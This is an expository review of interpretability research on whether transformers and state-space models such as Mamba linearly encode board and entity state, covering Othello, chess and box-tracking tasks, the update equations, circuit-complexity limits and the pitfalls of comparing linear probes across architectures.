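# Probing board and entity state in state-space models and transformers trained on the same task

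## Sequence models, world state and linear probes

A sequence model is a neural network that takes in a series of symbols and predicts the next one. The large language models behind chatbots are sequence models, and so are the much smaller networks that researchers train on written records of board games. These sequences can describe a situation, as when a list of chess moves describes a board or a story about things in boxes describes where the things are. Since about 2022, several groups have found that a network trained only to continue such sequences often forms an internal representation of the situation, even though it is never shown a board. Most of that evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Recurrent models, an older family that now includes state-space models such as Mamba, handle earlier input differently, and they may store the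 representation in a different place or keep it for a different length of time.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The symbols are called tokens, and each can be a word, a single character or a whole move in a game, depending on how the researchers divide their data. In next-token prediction, the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights only to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on the board game Othello, with a list of moves as input and the next move as the target. Neither the rules nor the board appeared in the data, yet after training on 20 million random legal games, the model's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. This is a task figure, which measures success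 at the training task but doesn't show how the model achieves it.

The model does a separate computation at each position in the sequence, called a token position. It first turns the token into a vector, which in the Othello model is a list of 512 numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (or blocks), each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running sum of the initial vector and the layers' outputs is called the residual stream. Interpretability researchers usually credit this idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model converts the sum into probabilities for the next token. An eight-layer model given ten moves therefore produces eighty vectors, one for each layer and position, and a researcher can inspect any of them.

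Mamba, like a transformer, has a residual stream, which Wang and Reid (2026) describe in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* as local to one token in both architectures. This makes the stream a natural place to compare them. However, Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that a Mamba block returns its output and the stream separately, before adding them together. Saving only the stream therefore leaves out that block's output.

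### Looking back and carrying forward

The architectures part ways over how information from earlier positions reaches the current one.

At each layer of a transformer, attention scores every earlier position for its relevance to the current one and takes in a mixture of what those positions hold, weighted by the scores. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, note that attention does not compress its context at all. The model stores the whole context, so the store grows with every token. A transformer can therefore leave a fact where it first appeared and select it only when processing a later token that requires it. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, say that transformers often do this.

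A recurrent model has a memory of fixed size, called its recurrent state. At each token, a recurrent layer updates its state by combining the old state with the new token. The layer cannot retrieve information that it did not keep. The LSTM (long short-term memory), introduced in 1997, uses learned gates to set how much of the memory to retain and how much to overwrite. State-space models simplify the update to a linear rule, which allows training to run over a whole sequence in parallel. In Mamba, the rule depends on the current token, so the model can retain information from a relevant token and ignore a filler word.

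A transformer can use every earlier move in its context to work out the position when it is needed, roughly as a person could from a written list of moves. A recurrent model, such as a state-space model, has a fixed-size state that it must update after each move. The architecture doesn't require that state to store the position in any particular form, or to store all of it.

A probe on Mamba can therefore read either the residual stream at a token or the recurrent state, which summarises everything up to that token. Even if the recurrent state contains a fact, a simple classifier may still be unable to recover it. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), a probe on the raw recurrent state of a pretrained Mamba put all 1,043 sentences of a grammaticality test into one class, including the 322 that belonged in the other, because its inputs were nearly the same for every sentence. That test concerned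 grammar rather than boards or boxes, but a probe for those could fail in the same way.

### Three kinds of data

The world state is the true situation that a token sequence describes. For a game, it is the board state, meaning what is on each square after the moves so far. For a text, it is the entity state, meaning where each object is or what value each variable holds. The definition is exact for games. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) observes that in Othello the moves and the fixed rules determine one board at every step, so a short program can compute the correct board at any point in any transcript.

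Othello is the simplest of the three sources of data. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all trapped discs change colour. In Li and colleagues' transcripts, each move is one token, such as C5, where the letter gives the row and the number gives the column. There are 60 tokens rather than 64 because the four centre squares are already occupied when play begins.

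The table follows a legal opening, C5 C4 D3 E6, with Black moving first. The last column tracks the single square D5.

| Token just read | Discs that change colour | Black discs | White discs | Next to move | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | D4, E5 | D5, E4 | Black | white |
| C5 | D5 | C5, D4, D5, E5 | E4 | White | black |
| C4 | D4 | C5, D5, E5 | C4, D4, E4 | Black | black |
| D3 | D4 | C5, D3, D4, D5, E5 | C4, E4 | White | black |
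| E6 | D5, E5 | C5, D3, D4 | C4, D5, E4, E5, E6 | Black | white |

D5 changes colour twice in four moves, but the vocabulary has no token for it because it is one of the four centre squares. A model can get its colour right only by combining several moves, which makes the board interesting to look for.

Chess records come in more than one form. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on the ordinary written notation, which begins like this:

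`1.e4 e5 2.Nf3`

In the chess transcript "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", White's king's pawn moves to e4, Black's moves to e5, and White's knight moves to f3. If every character is a token, a single move takes up several positions, and the board changes only once the move is complete. The notation also leaves out where a piece came from, so a reader must already know that the knight stood on g1 to know that it has just left that square. *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, which trained a Mamba model and a transformer on the same games, used this character-by-character scheme without the move numbers.

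Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, use a different notation, in which each move is written as its start and end squares (g1f3) and counts as one token. Their 75 state labels cover more than the pieces, including castling rights and whose turn it is. They train one transformer and several recurrent models to output this state directly after every move. The scores therefore measure accuracy on the trained task and cannot show whether a model trained only to predict the next move would represent the board without being trained to.

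The third kind of data is plain English. Kim and Schuster introduced a test in 2023 in which a text first describes the contents of several boxes, then reports changes, then asks about one box. As *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes the basic version, there are seven boxes and between one and twelve changes. A miniature in the same style, with three boxes, would be:

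*The key is in Box 1, the cup is in Box 2, Box 3 is empty. Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2. Remove the cup from Box 2. Box 2 contains the*

Box 2 holds the cup after the opening description, the cup and the key after the next sentence, and only the key after the removal, so the key is the right continuation. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) includes harder versions, with instructions to move "the contents" of one box to another without naming them. The reader has to know what the box contains at that moment or return to the sentence later and work it out.

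### The linear probe

To find out whether a vector inside the network contains the state of a square, researchers train a second, very small model on it. They run the finished network over many games with its weights frozen, save the activation (the vector) at one layer, and pair it with the true state. Then they fit a linear classifier to predict the state from the vector. This classifier is a linear probe:

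$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W x)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights with one row per class, and $p$ is a list of probabilities. Multiplying $W$ by $x$ gives each class a score. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labels Othello squares as mine, yours or empty rather than black, white or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the side about to move. After the second token in the table, C4, the disc on D5 is black and Black moves next, so the correct label for D5 is "mine". Suppose that $x$ is the 512-number residual stream at that position after some layer, and that the three rows of $W$ give invented scores of 4 for mine, 1 for yours and −1 for empty.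 The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 0.4, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006, so the probe correctly predicts "mine". One token later, after D3, the disc is still black but White is to move, so the correct label is "yours".

A full set of Othello probes repeats this for all 64 squares. With 512 numbers per vector and three classes per square, the set has 98,304 weights per layer. Chess needs 13 classes per square, one for empty and one for each of the six kinds of piece in each colour. Probe accuracy is the share of squares that the probe labels correctly on games it did not train on. World state is decodable when this accuracy is well above a relevant baseline.

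The probe is simple because a more powerful classifier might work out the board itself from a list of moves. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of its inputs. The colour of an Othello disc is not a linear function of the moves, so accurate predictions from a linear probe are good evidence that the network has already done the nonlinear computation.

A low probe accuracy is harder to interpret, because a layer can encode the information under different labels from those the probe uses. On the same Othello transformer, linear probes for "black" and "white" never got above about 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6%. A low score for a Mamba or transformer layer might likewise mean that the probe used the wrong labels.

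### At every step, or only where it is needed?

A recurrent model has only its running memory and cannot reread the text, so it ought to update the world state as each token arrives (incremental tracking), and a probe should be able to read that state at every step. A transformer can instead wait until a query position, a token position where its output depends on the state, and work out the answer there from the stored context (deferred computation). Probes can test whether the world state is readable at every step in recurrent models but only at query positions in transformers.

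*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested much the same alternatives in pretrained transformers on the boxes task, and its probe results favoured deferral. It did not probe any recurrent models, so the question remains open for them.

In Othello, the legal next moves depend on the board after every token, so every position is a query position. A transformer with a readable board throughout an Othello game has therefore not been shown to track state incrementally when the task does not require it. The boxes text has only one explicit question, at the end, but predictions before that point can also depend on the state. After the words "Move the key from Box", for example, the best guess at the next token depends on where the key is.

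The prediction about recurrent models may also be wrong. A fixed-size memory has to discard some information, and training rewards a model for keeping whatever helps predict the next token, which may be less than the full state.

### Readable is not the same as used

Even if a probe decodes the board perfectly at some layer, the model may not use that information to choose a move. The researcher trains the probe, and the network does not use its output. Nanda and colleagues therefore treat probing as correlational and run separate experiments to test for causation.

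Linear probes labelled about 75% of squares correctly on Karvonen's control models, which were chess transformers with random, untrained weights. These networks cannot play chess and do not use a board for anything. Much of the 75% presumably comes from regularities of the game, since many squares are empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time, but a probe score alone would not show that.

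A well-trained network can have a subtler form of the same problem. In Jiang's example, a layer holds the same fact twice, as $(y, y)$. The probe happens to read the first copy, while the later layers read only the second. The probe is perfectly accurate, but the copy it reads does not affect the output.

Testing whether a model uses what a probe finds requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues did this in Othello transformers, and the predicted moves largely followed the altered board. Deleting what a probe found can mislead. In Jiang's example, erasing the first copy of $y$ leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, which seems to prove that the model never needed $y$, although it was relying on the second copy throughout.

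## How recurrent models and transformers can carry state

Where a probe can find the state of a board or the contents of a box depends on what a model keeps in memory after each token and what its layers can compute from that memory. Most of this follows from the update equations. The sizes below assume a residual stream of 512 numbers, as in the Othello transformer, and $x_t$ is the input to a layer at token $t$.

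### What a layer keeps after each token

An LSTM layer in its now-standard form holds two vectors, a cell $c$ and an output $h$. At each token it computes

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_f), \quad i_t = \sigma(W_i[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_i), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_o)$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_c[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_c), \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ scales the old memory, the input gate $i_t$ scales the new content, and the output gate $o_t$ scales what the layer passes on. All three gates depend on $h_{t-1}$, so the effect of a token can depend on the tokens before it. After each step, the layer keeps $c_t$ and $h_t$, which at width 512 total 1,024 numbers regardless of how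 many tokens the model has processed.

Mamba has a simpler rule:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Gu and Dao apply the recurrence separately to each channel, meaning each entry of the layer's input vector, so $x_t$ is a single number and $h_t$ is a short list of $N$ numbers. The matrix $A_t$ is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the list by its own factor without mixing them. The factors come from $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ contains negative numbers learned in training and $\Delta_t$ is a positive step size that the layer computes from the current input. Every factor therefore lies between 0 and 1.

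With $N = 1$, $A = -1$ and $B = 1$, the rule reduces to a single gate:

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

Suppose the memory is 0.9 and the new input is 0.2. A gate of 0.01 gives 0.893, which leaves the memory almost intact, and a gate of 0.99 gives 0.207, which nearly replaces it. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the later version, Mamba-2, which works in much the same way, with a decay factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. Unlike an LSTM's gates, $g_t$ depends on the layer's current input and not on the layer's own memory. In a higher layer, that input already carries information about earlier tokens, but only through the layers below.

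Gu and Dao double the width inside each block, so a stream of 512 numbers gives 1,024 channels. Each channel commonly has 16 numbers of state, so the recurrent state of one layer has 16,384 numbers. The layer also keeps its last few inputs for a short convolution.

A transformer layer computes three vectors from $x_t$: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It then mixes the values of all tokens so far:

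$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. A large product $q_t \cdot k_j$ gives token $j$ a large share of the mixture. The layer adds $k_t$ and $v_t$ to its store and never changes the older entries.

| Layer | What it keeps | Numbers after 60 tokens | Numbers after 1,000 tokens |
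|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | cell and output | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Mamba | 16 numbers for each of 1,024 channels | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Transformer | a key and a value for every token | 61,440 | 1,024,000 |

These counts measure how many numbers a model can store, not how many facts, but they are relevant to what a recurrent model has to discard. An Othello game lasts at most 60 moves. Writing each move as a list of 60 zeros and ones takes 3,600 numbers in total, so a single Mamba layer of this size has room for the whole transcript. Training may not find such a scheme, but memory size alone doesn't force Mamba to turn the moves of a short game into a board.

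### Three cups, two methods

A ball starts under cup 1. Someone swaps whatever is under cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3. These swaps are written (1 2), (2 3) and (1 3).

The obvious method is to follow the ball: it goes to cup 2, then to cup 3, then back to cup 1. A recurrent model could hold this as three numbers with a 1 at the ball's position:

$$(1,0,0) \rightarrow (0,1,0) \rightarrow (0,0,1) \rightarrow (1,0,0)$$

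Each arrow is a matrix multiplication. For the swap (1 2), the matrix is

$$P_{12} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal 1s in the swap matrix move the ball from one slot to the other. The model can track the ball incrementally by discarding each swap after applying it and keeping only the ball's position.

The other method combines the swaps before locating the ball. Each token starts with its own swap, written as a map from old cup to new cup. In the first round, each token combines its map with the map from one place back. In the next round, it combines that result with the result from two places back. Applying the finished map to the starting cup gives the ball's position.

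| Token | Own swap | After one round | After two rounds | Ball is under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 2) | 1→2, 2→1, 3→3 | 1→2, 2→1, 3→3 | 1→2, 2→1, 3→3 | cup 2 |
| (2 3) | 1→1, 2→3, 3→2 | 1→3, 2→1, 3→2 | 1→3, 2→1, 3→2 | cup 3 |
| (1 3) | 1→3, 2→2, 3→1 | 1→3, 2→1, 3→2 | 1→1, 2→3, 3→2 | cup 1 |

After one round, the second and third tokens hold the same map, although the ball is under cup 3 at one and cup 1 at the other. The third token's map covers only the last two swaps, so a probe that reads only that map cannot locate the ball until after the next round.

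Each round doubles the number of swaps combined at each token, so 100 swaps need seven rounds. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine this way, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. A finite-state machine has a fixed list of possible states, such as the six arrangements of the cups, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input.

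The proof requires a network whose width grows with the number of states. That width is feasible for tracking three cups, but Othello has far more positions than any network has neurons. A transformer that tracks an Othello board must therefore exploit some structure of the game, for instance by handling squares separately.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) tested whether trained transformers compose swaps like this. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects, with the correct arrangement as the target after every token. If a model applied one permutation per layer, a linear probe on layer 5 should recover the arrangement for about 5% of positions, excluding chance guesses. If it composed permutations pairwise, the probe should recover about 32%. Probe accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth,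 as pairwise composition predicts, and they found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

As a partial shortcut, some of their models first computed whether the number of swaps so far was odd or even, which rules out half of the arrangements, and then composed the swaps to choose among the rest. The cup example has three swaps, so the result must be an odd permutation, and the final map is odd because it only exchanges 2 and 3. The researchers treat these patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence of an algorithm. They also trained the models to predict the arrangement itself, so next-token training might produce something else.

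### When one look-back is enough

The sentence "The key is now in Box B" is much easier to handle because it gives the key's location regardless of where the key was before. A transformer can answer a question about the key by looking back once to its latest mention. In Mamba, a gate close to 1 can replace the old location with the new one, and gates close to 0 can then preserve the new location through the following sentences.

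The wording of a text therefore determines how much state tracking it requires. "Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2" names the object and its destination, so the latest mention of the key is enough to locate it. The harder boxes texts, which move "the contents" of a box without naming them, can require a chain of look-backs. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) similarly argue in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that Kim and Schuster's boxes format does not belong to the hardest class of tracking problems, whereas a story in which five people keep trading coins does.

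Suppose that ten sentences about other objects come between the last mention of the key and the question. A transformer that defers computing the key's location until the question does not need to copy the location into the residual stream at any token in those sentences, so a probe applied there would have nothing to decode. To answer correctly, Mamba must carry the location through all ten sentences in its recurrent state.

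A fact held in Mamba's recurrent state need not appear in its residual stream. The matrix $C_t$, which depends on the current token, filters what passes from the recurrent state to the layer's output, so a layer can hold a fact for many tokens without writing it to the stream. A probe on the stream could therefore fail to find the fact in either architecture, even though Mamba carries it forward at every token.

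Composing by look-back and deferring are separate choices. In the cup table, every token ends up with the ball's correct position because all tokens do their look-backs at the same time. A transformer that works this way never updates a running state, but a probe on its last layers would recover the ball's correct position at every token. If the transformer deferred, it would compose the swaps only at the token where someone asks about the ball. A recurrent model can also defer, within limits, by storing the three swaps and working out their effect later.

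### Why a late result cannot reach an early layer

In a transformer, each layer at a given token reads only what the layer below produced at that token and earlier ones. If layer 6 computes a fact at token 10, only layers 7 and above can use it at token 11. This makes training fast because the computer can run layer 1 for all tokens at once, then layer 2, and so on. A connection from a late layer back to an early one at the next token would force the computer to process the tokens one after another.

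Mozer and colleagues argue that a transformer's depth limits how long it can track a changing world. Tracking requires computing $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$ repeatedly, where $s_t$ is the state after token $t$. If each state depends on the one before, the transformer must compute $s_t$ at least one layer above $s_{t-1}$. The state therefore moves to higher layers as the sequence continues, until no layers are left. Long before that, the early layers can no longer access the state, which they could have used to interpret the next token.

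Mozer and colleagues give the example of a story about a man who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Lepori and colleagues had found in 2025 that Gemma 2 9B, a transformer from Google, represents an ambiguous word like "bank" as a mixture of its meanings in the early layers and resolves it to one meaning only in deeper layers. The early layers at later tokens cannot use the resolved meaning. A Gemini model discussed footwear for a river bank, but when it was then asked whether the man would find a cash machine at this bank, it replied that this was highly likely. Mozer and colleagues add that newer models make this mistake much less often.

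Running the same layers several times doesn't remove the limit, since it only adds depth. Writing out intermediate results gets around it, because each written token re-enters the network at the first layer. Mozer and colleagues consider this a wasteful way to track ordinary facts and recommend recurrent designs instead.

The argument holds for a model that applies one update per layer. It is weaker for a model that can combine updates or look up the answer. The paper acknowledges that composing updates in pairs needs only logarithmic depth, that looking back often turns a tracking problem into a retrieval problem, and that a model can update two independent objects separately. For example, the Othello transformer has eight layers and games run to about 60 moves, so it cannot be updating the board by one move per layer, yet linear probes recover the board almost perfectly.

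Mamba has part of the same restriction. Each layer passes its recurrent state to the same layer at the next token, and nothing passes from a later layer down to an earlier one. An LSTM stack has no downward connections either, but each layer applies a nonlinear function when it updates its state, whereas Mamba's state update is linear, with nonlinear computations around it.

### What theory allows, and why

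Theorists compare architectures by how the number of sequential steps they need grows with input length when other work can run in parallel. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size with majority gates. $\mathsf{NC}^1$ contains all of these problems, and its circuits can also grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe that $\mathsf{NC}^1$ is strictly larger than $\mathsf{TC}^0$, but nobody has proved it.

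Tracking five objects as they are shuffled is among the hardest problems in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. Tracking three is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, because a circuit can reduce the sequence to a running count of swaps modulo 2 and another of three-way rotations modulo 3. The cup example is therefore easier in principle than it looks, and the problem becomes seriously hard only at five cups.

Liu and colleagues show that the same boundary applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers. Their proof uses a 1960s theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which states that every finite-state machine can be broken into simple parts. When the machine contains no shuffle as complex as that of five objects, the parts are counters that wrap around and memory cells that a new input can overwrite. One transformer layer can simulate either kind of part, because attention can sum over all earlier tokens for a counter or pick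 out the latest relevant token for a memory cell. The number of parts doesn't depend on the sequence length, so the number of layers doesn't either. For five-object shuffles, a constant number of layers is impossible unless $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ are equal.

One might expect Mamba to escape this limit because it has a recurrent state. Merrill and colleagues prove that it does not. Writing out the recurrence in full gives

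$$h_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \left(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\right) B_j x_j$$

Each earlier token contributes one term, scaled by the factors of all the tokens after it. Because the matrices are diagonal, each bracket is a product of ordinary numbers in each slot. Constant-depth circuits can multiply or add a list of numbers, so they can compute the $t$ successive steps in a constant number of parallel ones. A Mamba model with a fixed number of layers therefore stays inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, like a transformer, and under the usual conjecture it cannot track five cups through sequences of every length.

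Diagonal matrices commute, meaning that their product is the same in either order, but the order of cup swaps matters. Applying (1 2) and then (2 3) moves the ball from cup 1 to cup 3, while the reverse order moves it to cup 2. Terzić, Menet and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*, point out that a recurrence whose matrix varies with the input can take diagonal form only if all of its matrices commute, and swap matrices do not. Mamba is still sensitive to order in a limited sense, because later tokens can shrink what earlier ones wrote to the state, which is enough to track the latest location of a key.

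In Merrill and colleagues' analysis, two changes remove the limit. One applies a nonlinear function at every step, which turns the layer into a conventional recurrent network. The other lets the input choose a full matrix instead of a diagonal one. In their experiments, each model output the running product of a sequence of shuffles, and the researchers looked for the fewest layers that gave more than 90% accuracy. A simple recurrent network and the full-matrix model needed one layer at every length tested. Transformers, Mamba and an older state-space model needed more layers as the sequences grew, even for a type of shuffle that lies within $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so the theoretical limit is not the only difficulty. The transformers needed at least as many layers as Mamba and often more.

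Chess falls into the hard class if each move is written only as a start square and an end square, the format Walker and Lyons use. Merrill and colleagues prove this with a twelve-move sequence that swaps two pieces and leaves the rest of the board unchanged, so a long game can encode any sequence of swaps. They suggest that ordinary notation, which names the piece, may be easier. The proof uses artificial positions in which pieces shuffle back and forth, and it implies little about how well a model tracks a normal game of limited length.

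Parity exposes a different weakness. The task is to say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, like tracking a light switch that each 1 flips. A recurrent model can do this with a single number that starts at 1 and gets multiplied by −1 whenever a 1 arrives. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the memory runs

$$1 \rightarrow -1 \rightarrow -1 \rightarrow 1 \rightarrow -1$$

and the negative sign at the end means odd. Mamba cannot do it, because its factors lie between 0 and 1 and never change a sign. On a long run of ones, its memory settles towards a fixed value or keeps growing in one direction. With a fixed number of digits, the values after $k$ and $k+1$ ones eventually become the same.

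*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extends this result beyond diagonal matrices by proving that a linear recurrent model cannot solve parity at every length if all the eigenvalues of its matrices are positive real numbers or zero. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix scales certain directions, and for a diagonal matrix they are the diagonal entries. *M²RNN* (2026) still lists positive eigenvalues as typical of Mamba. The proof is consistent with parity lying in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ because Grazzi and colleagues hold the number of digits fixed, while Merrill and colleagues let it grow slowly with the length of the sequence.

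Replacing each factor $s$ with $2s - 1$ stretches the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. This change raised Mamba's task accuracy on parity from chance to perfect, even on strings longer than those in training. It doesn't help with counting modulo 3, because repeated multiplication by a real number can alternate between two values but cannot cycle through three.

Swaps need a matrix that mixes slots. DeltaNet, another linear recurrent model, uses matrices of the form $I - \beta vv^\top$, where $v$ is a vector of length one and $\beta$ is a number that the layer computes from the input. With $\beta = 2$ and $v = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, this is the cup matrix $P_{12}$. The usual version of DeltaNet cannot produce this matrix because it keeps $\beta$ below 1. When Grazzi and colleagues widened the range, a one-layer DeltaNet learned to track five objects through sequences of swaps, while Mamba did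 poorly with either range. A state-space model's ability to follow the cups therefore depends on the details of $A_t$, and a result for Mamba may not hold for related models. These newer designs still have a fixed-size memory, which *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes limits them on tasks that require recalling many details.

### Capacity and content

The theorems establish which computations a model could perform with some setting of its weights, but not which weights training will find. An LSTM can in principle simulate any finite-state machine, but one trained on chess transcripts may not represent the board in its hidden state.

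A Mamba layer could solve parity on short strings by counting the ones and leaving a later computation to decide whether the total is odd. Its recurrent state would then hold a count. Because odd and even numbers alternate as the count rises, no linear probe could separate them from the count alone, even though the model would answer correctly. The parity itself might become readable only in the residual stream after the later computation. A low probe score on the recurrent state would therefore not show that the model fails to compute parity.

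The lack of a recurrent state is equally weak evidence about what a transformer computes. Its layers can recompute the state at every token, as they do in the cup table, and a probe on the right layer would find it there. Whether a transformer does this or computes the state only after the question appears depends on its training task as well as its architecture.

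## Making probe results comparable across architectures

Researchers sometimes say that a model "exposes" the state of a board or a story. This can mean that the model's recurrent memory holds the state (storage), that a linear probe recovers the state from the residual stream at the same token (readability), or that a probe recovers it even at tokens where the next output doesn't depend on it (readability without need). A Mamba model could store a state that never appears in its residual stream, or it could store only the moves and compute the board in the residual stream whenever the next output depends on it.

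| Claim | Where to probe | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The recurrent state | Whether the state reaches the stream |
| Readability | The residual stream at query positions | Whether the memory holds the state or only the facts needed to compute it |
| Readability without need | The residual stream at tokens whose next output does not depend on the state | Why training produced it, and whether the model uses it |

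### Storage in the recurrent memory

For a recurrent model, task accuracy is some evidence that the state stores relevant information. If Mamba correctly names the box that holds the key after ten sentences about other objects, its recurrent states must have carried information that determines the answer. Task accuracy can't show whether they carried the location itself or the facts needed to work it out, but a probe on the recurrent state can help distinguish the two.

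Such a probe is harder to run well than a probe on the stream. In *Lost in State Space*, the classifier that put every sentence of the grammar test into one class used the recurrent state of Mamba-130M, a small pretrained model. The same kind of classifier scored about 0.25 on the model's token outputs, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The failure doesn't show that the recurrent state had lost the information, because the researchers averaged the 16 numbers in each channel before probing, which discards most of the state. On a sentiment task, the averaged state did reasonably well, with 79.0% accuracy against 84.4% for averaged token outputs, in a single run of each.

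Scaling may also have hurt the probe's performance. The state vectors of two unrelated sentences differed only in the third or fourth decimal place, and the classifier normalised each vector separately, which leaves nearly identical vectors nearly identical. Rescaling each coordinate across all the training examples, as Jiang does when probing the stream, would magnify those small differences. A failed probe on an averaged, badly scaled state is therefore weak evidence that the memory lacks the information.

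### Reading the state where the output does not need it

An Othello model has to predict the next move at every position in the game, which requires the current board each time. Even near-perfect probe accuracy therefore can't show whether the model updates a stored board with each move or recomputes the board from the whole list of moves at every token.

To separate them, a researcher needs tokens at which the state is irrelevant to the next output. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduces a small numerical task with this property. Each position $n$ has a random number $x_n$ and a random switch. The correct output is $x_n$ if the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten preceding numbers if it is on. The value $\sin(10x_n)$ can therefore matter only at later positions, so a model could wait to compute it until a switch comes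 on.

Wu and colleagues found that their two-layer transformers computed each sine straight away. After the first layer, linear probes at position $n$ found $\sin(10x_n)$ but no sines for earlier positions. They also report that the models learned to compute the sine in advance even when it usually went unused. With the switch on 1% of the time, the chance that no later position needs a given sine is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. The normalised error in that setting was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for transformers trained without any learning signal from later positions back to earlier ones, and 1.26 for always answering zero.

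This complicates the prediction that transformers defer computation. A two-layer transformer that waited would have to compute ten sines and add them within its last layer, which is much harder than adding ten values it had already computed. In ordinary language modelling, Wu and colleagues found little sign that models the size of GPT-2 compute values in advance, though doing so became more important with scale and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B. Whether a transformer defers a computation may therefore depend on its size and on how much it can compute at the end.

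Othello can still provide a partial test, because some squares matter to the next move and others don't. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on random Othello games. They called an occupied square useful if changing the colour of its disc would change which moves are legal, and useless otherwise. Linear probes recovered the useless squares better than chance but less well than the useful ones, and the gap grew with depth.

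Rofin and colleagues then retrained the network and measured which parts of the training signal led it to represent each square. The signal from the immediate next move strengthened the representation of useful squares and had no detectable effect on useless ones. The signal from later moves strengthened the representation of useless squares, because predictions of those moves can draw on what the network computed earlier. Weight sharing also contributed, because the same weights run at every position, so a computation that helps at one position also takes place at others where it doesn't help. The evidence comes from one training run, and the influence measurements covered only 16 central squares.

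Recurrent models also reuse their weights at every position. Mamba could therefore compute a state at positions where it isn't needed, as a by-product of computing it at other positions. Finding that state with a probe would not show that Mamba was maintaining it for later use.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out that when several descriptions of the situation can be decoded from a model, a standard probe can't show which one the model relies on. They instead adapt a model to many small artificial datasets whose labels depend only on the true state, then check whether it treats two sequences with the same state alike. Their Othello models relied more on the set of legal next moves than on the board itself. Two different boards can allow the same moves, so this fits the weaker representation of useless squares that Rofin and colleagues found.

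### Choosing the same tensor

A fair comparison also requires probing equivalent tensors (arrays of numbers) in both models. With the usual expansion factor of 2, a Mamba layer of width 512 with 32 numbers of state per channel holds 1,024 × 32 = 32,768 recurrent values, while the residual stream holds 512 values at each token. The keys and values stored by a transformer layer of the same width exceed the Mamba layer's total after 32 tokens.

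These sizes also determine how many weights the probe has. A three-class probe for one Othello square has 1,536 weights if it reads the stream and 98,304 if it reads the full recurrent state. The larger probe can fit many more accidental patterns in its training data, so comparing a recurrent-state probe on Mamba with a stream probe on a transformer would confound differences between the models with differences between the probes.

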